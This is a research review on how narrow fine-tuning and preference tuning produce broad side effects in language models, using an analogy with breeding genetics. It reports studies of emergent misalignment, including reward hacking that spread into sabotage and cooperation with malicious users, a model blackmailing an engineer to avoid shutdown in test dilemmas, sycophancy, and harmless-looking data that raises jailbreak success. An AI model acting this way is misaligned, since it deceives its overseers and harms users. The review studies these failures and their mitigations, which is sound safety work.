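In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by fine-tuning models on 6,000 programming requests that didn't ask for insecure code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostile views. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

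*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The second control matters more because its answers had the same kind of flaws, so writing insecure code is not enough to make a model malicious. The effect seems to be linked to giving bad code to someone who wanted good code.

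The fine-tuning set contained insecure code but no malicious advice, so the model can't have learned to link the two from seeing them together there. The weights presumably acquired the link earlier, from pretraining text, in which people who secretly sabotage code are probably more likely than others to say malicious things. A model that learns from text in which two traits go together may come to use the same weights for both. In animals, however, linkage disequilibrium never turns into pleiotropy merely because two gene variants have often occurred together.

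The effect varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on several narrow datasets and found that average harmlessness scores on individual questions could range from 73 to 99, where lower is worse. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in these scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity for training and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar where the two kinds of question had overlapped more beforehand.

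Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect must therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training regardless of what the examples contain.

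All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the models imitated examples rather than responding to selection. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its actual models. The model learned to earn rewards without solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. It also started to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although it was rewarded only for passing the programming tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This matches the educational control in the first study and is the closest result here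 to a correlated response that runs through the weights. However, the reward came from an automatic check, not a rater's preferences.

### Do the gradients show the link?

Reddy and colleagues used gradients to look for the link between insecure code and malice. They collected misaligned answers from fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral models and measured how closely the gradient of each training example matched the gradients of those answers. If the formula explains the effect, insecure examples should match better than secure ones. They did in the fine-tuned models, where a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60% of the time in Qwen and 87% in Mistral.

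In the same models before fine-tuning, the figures were only 55% and 43%, where chance is 50%, so measuring the gradients in advance would have given a developer almost no warning. The figures after fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because the models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could make the two sets of gradients differ for other reasons. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored Mistral's misaligned answers instead of its own, the insecure examples came out ahead only 25% of the time.

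These results don't contradict the studies that found stable gradients. A large table of similarities can keep nearly the same overall direction while the small part that separates secure from insecure code changes completely. Reddy and colleagues also used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of each network, so they could have missed a link in the earlier blocks.

Gradients worked better for finding ordinary examples that weaken a model's safety. He et al. (2024), whose work Reddy et al. build on, picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. After a model was fine-tuned on them, more than 70% of attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or math questions.

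Reddy and colleagues tried the reverse on the supervised fine-tuning data for Tulu 3. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. The table shows how often a standard attack succeeded.

| Model | Trained on all examples | 20% removed by a model judging safety | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
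| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Having a judge read the examples hardly helped, which suggests that the harm did not come from anything visibly unsafe in them. The examples removed by gradient included arithmetic word problems and solutions in which a program had crashed. Changing the data can evidently weaken the effect of a weight link, but only if the developer knows which data to change, which may not be clear from the text. Removing more examples wasn't better, since attacks on Llama again succeeded 39% of the time when 40% of the examples were gone.

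### Disabling the shared weights

Geneticists can test whether a gene affects two traits by disabling it and seeing whether both change. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a model's weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of answers that a misaligned model had given. They then set the weights with large estimated effects to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

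Models with these weights disabled still learned the narrow behaviour, but they became less misaligned on other subjects. Disabling weights chosen using one kind of bad advice usually also reduced the misalignment that spread from another kind. Disabling random weights had no such effect, and neither did disabling the weights that help a model comply with harmful requests.

This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment depends on shared weights, because the researchers changed the weights while keeping the fine-tuning data the same. It also shows that the sharing is only partial. If exactly the same weights produced bad medical advice and general malice, disabling them would have prevented both. Geneticists would expect much the same of two traits that share only some of their genes.

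Preference tuning may change which traits share weights. Orgad and colleagues used the same method on the weights behind harmful answers in successive versions of Olmo 3. In the versions before DPO, disabling these weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse. From DPO onwards, disabling them impaired harmful answers even when refusal was blocked, and left most other abilities intact. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. But if safety training is the cause, as they suggest, a table of which traits share weights made before preference tuning would be partly out of date afterwards.

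### Training that stays where it is

Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that whether training on a narrow kind of good behaviour makes a model broadly good depends heavily on the examples. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well.

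The answers in those examples often ignored the temptation without comment. When the researchers used answers that discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. Another dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of dilemmas. In it, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never tempted. This dataset also produced the best score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the audit results much less.

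The advice dataset looked less like the tests but carried over better, so similarity between prompts is a poor guide to what training will change. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think that giving reasons teaches principles, which apply more widely than actions do. The gradient formula suggests an additional explanation. The first set of examples came from the model's own answers, filtered to remove misbehaviour. Training a model on unfiltered samples of its own answers would not change it on average, because the gradients cancel. Filtering leaves a net gradient, but a small one if the model already behaves well in most of the samples. When ∇r̄ is small, all traits change little, however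 closely they are linked.

Good behaviour in one setting also failed to carry over to another. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, and the model misbehaved when it was acting on its own with tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that safety training on chat-style prompts made their reward-hacking model behave well in chat but not in tasks where it used tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made behaviour on the tests improve faster, even though the conversations didn't require using the tools. Claude was also more likely to misbehave when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

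Most of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. The comparisons also used only one company's models.

Lindsey (2026), at the same company, is more pessimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as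 large. This shows that the effects of training can carry over widely, but it doesn't establish that they usually do, because these methods were chosen as the best from a search.

### Telling the two kinds of link apart

Whether one trait changes with another seems to depend on whether the rewarded answers combine them, whether their gradients align in that particular model at that stage of training, and how strong the optimization is. Gradient alignment is the hardest of these to judge from outside the model. Training on insecure code changed behaviour on other subjects when the code betrayed the user but not when the user had asked for it, so the effect depended more on what the behaviour implied about the assistant than on what the text contained.

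Random mating breaks up linkage disequilibrium, and a developer could similarly break up a correlation between traits in the training data. To test the link between brevity and hedging, the developer would build two sets of preference pairs about bridges, with the shorter answer winning in every pair. In the first set, the shorter answers would hedge less, as they might naturally. In the second, they would hedge exactly as often as the longer ones. The developer would tune copies of one model on each set at the same KL strength and measure hedging on both bridge and medical questions.

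If hedging fell only with the first set, the link was in the data. If it fell equally with both sets, that would point to the weights, and if it fell less with the second set, both contributed. Repeated runs and further copies with the winners reversed would serve as controls.

DPO suits this experiment because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. PPO and GRPO train on answers the model generates, and its short answers may again hedge less, which would restore the association between length and hedging that the developer had removed.

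Some existing experiments come close to this design. In the arithmetic experiment with hints, making the hints less reliable was enough to stop the model from copying them, as expected of a data link. The warm models made more errors even though the rewriting instructions had kept the facts in their examples unchanged. That looks more like a weight link, at least in Llama-70b, which became more accurate when trained to be cold.

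## Can side effects be forecast or prevented, and at what cost?

Training several copies of a model to find out how two traits are linked is expensive, and a developer can't do it for every trait that might change. It would be cheaper to forecast side effects from the data and then correct the data or the reward before training. These forecasts can be accurate for prompts like those in the training data, but they are much less accurate for behaviour on other prompts. Prevention often works, but it usually weakens the training's intended effect.

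### Why the Price equation cannot forecast

As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the Price equation accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast new ones. The covariance rule uses the reward, which is known in advance, but the covariance changes along with the model. In the example with four kinds of answer, the covariance between "unusual" and reward started at −0.1. If it had stayed there, the share of unusual answers would have fallen from 40% to an impossible −10% by λ = 5, when the actual share was 20%.

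Predicting how the covariance will change only moves the problem, because under the ideal formula

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\text{Cov}_\lambda(z,r) = E_\lambda\!\left[(z-\bar z)(r-\bar r)^2\right]$$

The average on the right also changes, at a rate that depends on a more complicated average, and so on without end. A forecast needs an assumption that stops this chain. Soubki and colleagues call such an assumption a closure. For example, if traits and rewards together follow a bell curve, the average on the right is zero and the covariance stays constant. Breeders make a similar assumption when they use one G matrix for several generations, and their predictions get worse once selection has changed the matrix.

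A developer who trusted the ideal formula could avoid the chain by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting each by e^(λr). But at high pressure, a few top-scoring answers would dominate the estimate. The method also covers only the sampled prompts, so it can't predict how training on bridges might affect answers about medicine.

### Forecasting from preference pairs

The simplest forecast for DPO is that the model will become more like the chosen answers and less like the rejected ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs made for the Olmo models. They ran the pairs through an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick out features of each answer, then grouped features that tended to occur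 together. They predicted that groups more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones would become more common.

After DPO, these forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, probably in part because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The difference between chosen and rejected answers is close to a breeder's selection differential. This difference is weak evidence of what raters wanted, but it can still predict well how tuning will change the model, because the model learns from all of an answer's traits. If chosen answers contain more links, the model will probably write more links, whether or not raters cared about them.

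Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's shorter account of the same work, describes several surprises in the data, including chosen answers that complied with harmful requests presented as fiction and others that praised users for nonsensical theories of physics. After DPO, the model did both more often. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the increased praise for nonsensical physics.

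The researchers tested their forecasts on prompts from Dolci itself, so the 90% figure applies to changes on familiar prompts. It doesn't measure how well the method predicts changes that spread through the weights to other subjects.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found such directions by prompting a model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing its activity in the two cases. Moving the activity along the direction makes the trait stronger or weaker. The vectors also predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused.

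A direction measured before tuning can help forecast side effects only if it still works after tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the fully trained model.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used a related method on actual preference data. They measured how the model's activity differed between the answers in each DPO pair, and how far that difference pointed towards particular values. These measurements required no training and predicted changes in Olmo 3's values with a rank correlation of 0.74. One such change was that safety-related values fell during DPO, after rising during supervised fine-tuning.

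In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, with DPO and, in separate runs, with supervised fine-tuning. They then used dilemmas in which two values conflict to measure how each run changed the model's adherence to all 66. The results form a table of correlated responses, like those a breeder would get by selecting a separate line of hens for each trait.

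Forecasts based on the similarity between two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with this table. The best methods based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. These forecasts used generic examples of each value and no information about the training data, so the 0.45 isn't directly comparable with the 0.74 for Olmo.

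The table also provides a rough test of whether links are symmetric, as the gradient formula predicts. Its correlation with a symmetrised copy of itself averaged 0.89. Even a table with no symmetry would have a correlation of about 0.71, because half of each entry in the copy comes from the original. If both directions vary equally, 0.89 implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the effect of training value A on value B and the effect of training B on A.

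Forecasting where a known problem will spread may be easier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured models' internal activity on different prompts before fine-tuning. In twelve settings, it found that misalignment after fine-tuning was weaker on prompts where this activity had been further from that on the training prompts.

### From Data to Behavior

In some datasets, neither people nor language models can spot what a model will learn. A model trained on number sequences, for example, can come to prefer pandas if the sequences came from a model that already preferred them. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activity while it answered test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. On one model, this took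 about a fifth to a quarter as much computing time as training.

The table shows how often that model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite when asked.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for the first two, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Adding more of the average made the model's text incoherent long before the forecast for Reagan got near 98%. The preference for New York fell because of fine-tuning itself, since training on ordinary data reduced it to 0.8%. It was slightly higher after training on the biased data than in that control.

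Forecasts of unsafe answers were also mixed. The rate of unsafe answers was 40.8% before training. It rose to 45.4% after training on insecure code, close to the forecast of 44.9%. After training on ordinary instructions with no safety content, it rose to 44.9%, below the forecast of 52.1%.

Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and used the best result as their forecast. If "best" means closest to the truth, a developer couldn't make that choice before training. *Where do LLM values come from* notes that the developer also has to know what behaviour to test for.

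### What breeders pay to hold a trait constant

Breeders usually select on several traits at once by combining them into a score, called a selection index. The best weights for the score are

$$b = P^{-1}Ga$$

where *a* lists how much the breeder values each trait, and P and G are again the observed and inherited variances and covariances. Suppose the breeder of the invented hens values only egg number. The formula gives egg number a weight of 0.55 and egg weight a weight of −0.51. She should favour hens with light eggs, although she doesn't care about egg weight, because light eggs are a sign of genes for laying many. If she keeps the same share of her flock as before, egg number rises by 0.61 instead of 0.50. But the eggs become 0.39 lighter instead of 0.20, so the more efficient selection has a larger side effect.

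In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog published a restricted index, which improves the traits a breeder values while holding others constant. Selecting the hens on egg number alone made their eggs 0.2 lighter. Also selecting for heavier eggs, with a strength of 0.4, adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to egg weight and cancels that loss. Egg number then rises by 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is 32% less than the 0.5 gained by selecting on egg number alone.

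That loss is the square of the genetic correlation, −0.57, and the same rule holds for any two traits:

$$\text{fraction of the gain lost} = \frac{G_{12}^2}{G_{11}G_{22}} = r_A^2$$

The breeder must also select more strictly, because she is now choosing on two traits. If she keeps the same share of her flock as before, egg number rises by only 0.28.

If two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.1, holding the second constant reduces the gain in the first by 1%. The reduction is 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 or −1, the breeder can't improve one trait without changing the other. Small reductions can add up to 40% of the gain if the breeder holds ten traits constant, each with a correlation of 0.2 with the desired trait and none correlated with each other.

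For a language model, the rule holds at low selection pressure, with covariances across the model's answers in place of genetic ones. In the example with four kinds of answer, "unusual" and approval have a correlation of −0.41. Keeping unusual answers at 40% should therefore cost about a sixth of the initial gain in approval. The developer can do it by adding a bonus to the reward for unusual answers. At higher pressures, the ideal formula gives these results:

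| Selection pressure (λ) | Bonus needed | Share approved without bonus | Share approved with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

At λ = 5 the trade-off has almost disappeared, because the reference model already gave some answers that were both unusual and approved, and strong selection with a bonus makes these common enough. A correlation between traits slows improvement at first, but it doesn't prevent a good final result if answers with the right combination exist. The right bonus depends on the selection pressure, however. A bonus of 0.42 works at very low pressure, but at λ = 5 it would raise the share of unusual answers to about 67%.

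### Penalising the unwanted trait

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(y) = r(y) - c\,s(y)$$

Here s(y) is the unwanted trait's score in answer y, and c is the strength of the penalty. A negative c rewards a trait worth protecting. The developer must be able to score the trait on a single answer, so the method works for hedging or length but not directly for diversity, which is measured across several answers.

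Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea of correcting the reward, which Soubki and colleagues did not test. They used scores read from the model's internal activity and applied the correction during DPO to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO had made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Of the methods they tried, only the correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's gain in general accuracy, and a larger correction increased refusals further.

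The same method did little to reduce sycophancy. Increasing the penalty lowered sycophancy only to its level before DPO, which was already high. A very strong penalty reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so if both are equally sycophantic, the penalties cancel. Bhalla and colleagues found few pairs outside physics in which one answer was clearly more sycophantic than the other.

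Problems limited to one kind of prompt were also hard to remove. The researchers targeted four, including sycophancy about physics, but only invented web links became less common by a statistically reliable amount. Goodfire reports that these links were still more common than before DPO.

### Removing examples

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and remove the examples that teach the trait, or relabel them, as Movva and colleagues did with votes against refusals. Rosser and Lee tried removal on the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Removing examples with bold text, or with phrases such as "your feelings are valid", mostly had little effect on how often the trained model used either.

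One reason that removing examples of a trait doesn't always prevent it may be that other examples teach it less visibly. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of some questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the earlier supervised data, and suggest that other DPO examples strengthened what the model had already learned.

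Choosing examples by their measured effect on the model can work better than looking for visible signs of the trait. *Concept Influence* used a trait vector to select the safest 5% of a dataset. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and scored substantially lower for "evil" behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used gradients to estimate each example's influence, and could raise or lower emergent misalignment by selecting examples based on those estimates. But the researchers couldn't explain what made some examples more influential, and the most influential ones differed between models, so a developer might have to repeat the analysis for every new model.

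### Protecting variety

Variety exists only across many answers, so protecting it requires a different kind of correction. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, tries to make all good answers equally likely. The developer first sets a score above which an answer counts as good. In each batch, the algorithm finds the good answer z that was most probable under the reference model. It leaves the rewards of bad answers alone and gives every good answer y the reward

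$$r'(y) = r(z) + \tau\left[\log p_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

Rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the ideal formula, this bonus exactly cancels an answer's lower starting probability, so all good answers end up equally common. With the four kinds of answer at λ = 5, approved conventional answers make up about 79% of the total after ordinary tuning, and approved unusual ones about 20%. With MARA, each of these two kinds makes up just under 50%.

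GX-Chen and colleagues tried this on their task of writing 1 or 2, where ordinary training nearly always left the model writing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the answers. RLOO in the table is a training algorithm similar to GRPO.

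| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a second model | Number of different answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 4.0 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL averaged over the reference model | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

The researchers say in their summary that MARA improves diversity "with no loss in quality". The rewards support the claim about quality, but the gain in diversity is less clear. The counts of different answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the small rise with the usual penalty could be due to chance. Semantic diversity stayed below its starting level. In a separate test on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules, but their broad structural variety was about the same. None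 of the language models had more than three billion parameters.

MARA also treats all answers above the cut-off alike. If the cut-off is low, an adequate story becomes as likely as an excellent one.

Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, separates the two jobs of the KL penalty. One weight, τ_H, rewards variety, and another, τ_ref, keeps answers close to those of the reference model. The ideal distribution becomes

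$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau_{\text{ref}}/\tau_H}\; e^{r(y)/\tau_H}$$

When the two weights are equal, this is ordinary preference tuning. In the earlier example of a 60% majority, a model tuned with both weights at 0.1 gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Raising τ_H to 0.2 reduces this to 88%, and raising it to 1 reduces it to 60%, which matches the share of raters who prefer that answer.

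Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B. They compared it with the usual way of getting more variety, sampling a DPO model at a higher temperature. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. On multiple-choice questions, higher settings of τ_H also made answer probabilities better calibrated than the base model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

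The extra variety hurt performance on easy and medium mathematics problems, where the most likely answer is usually right. Ordinary DPO did best on these. On the hardest school mathematics problems, however, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO when each model had 128 tries. Quality also fell at high settings of τ_H. The researchers found a moderate setting best, partly because some disagreement between raters is error that a model shouldn't reproduce. They did not test larger models.

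Developers can also protect variety by changing how they select preference pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have the model write a pool of answers to each prompt. The chosen answer is the rarest of those with high quality scores, and the rejected answer is the most common of those with low scores. The model is then trained on these pairs with DPO as usual. Using an eight-billion-parameter model, they report more varied stories and character descriptions with similar quality.

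This method rewards rarity directly, so the typicality term that normally reduces entropy can increase it instead. But the chosen answer may not be the best. If three good stories score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and the last is the rarest, training favours the 0.80 story. A higher quality threshold reduces this loss of quality but leaves fewer rare answers to choose from.

### When the score is not the trait

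These corrections all depend on a score, and training selects on that score rather than on the trait it is meant to measure. By the covariance rule, a small penalty on the score s changes any other answer-level trait w at a rate of −c Cov(w, s). If the score also responds to something harmless or useful, the penalty will reduce that too.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce single elements of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, and found that targeting one usually reduced the others as well. Some of their scores were trained to detect one element but in effect measured decorative style in general. Scores from sparse autoencoders were more specific but reduced the targeted element less.

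A score can also miss part of the trait. Suppose 60% of a model's answers correct a user's mistake and 40% agree with it. Half of the agreeing answers contain a phrase such as "you're absolutely right", and the developer's detector flags only those phrases. If raters give every agreeing answer one extra point, tuning at λ = 1 raises agreement to 64%. With a penalty large enough to eliminate the flagged phrases, agreement still rises to 48%. The detector would then find nothing, so the developer would notice the increase only by checking the answers in another way.

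MARA's bonus has a similar weakness. It is meant to protect unusual answers, but it could also select for long ones. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers are usually less probable than short ones, however ordinary their content. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, an answer with 200 tokens gets 10 points more than one with 100 tokens at τ = 0.1.

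Scores based on internal activity can become less accurate during training. Bhalla and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards refusal while they trained it, and afterwards the same push had less effect. Recalculating the direction of the push from the trained model only partly solved the problem.
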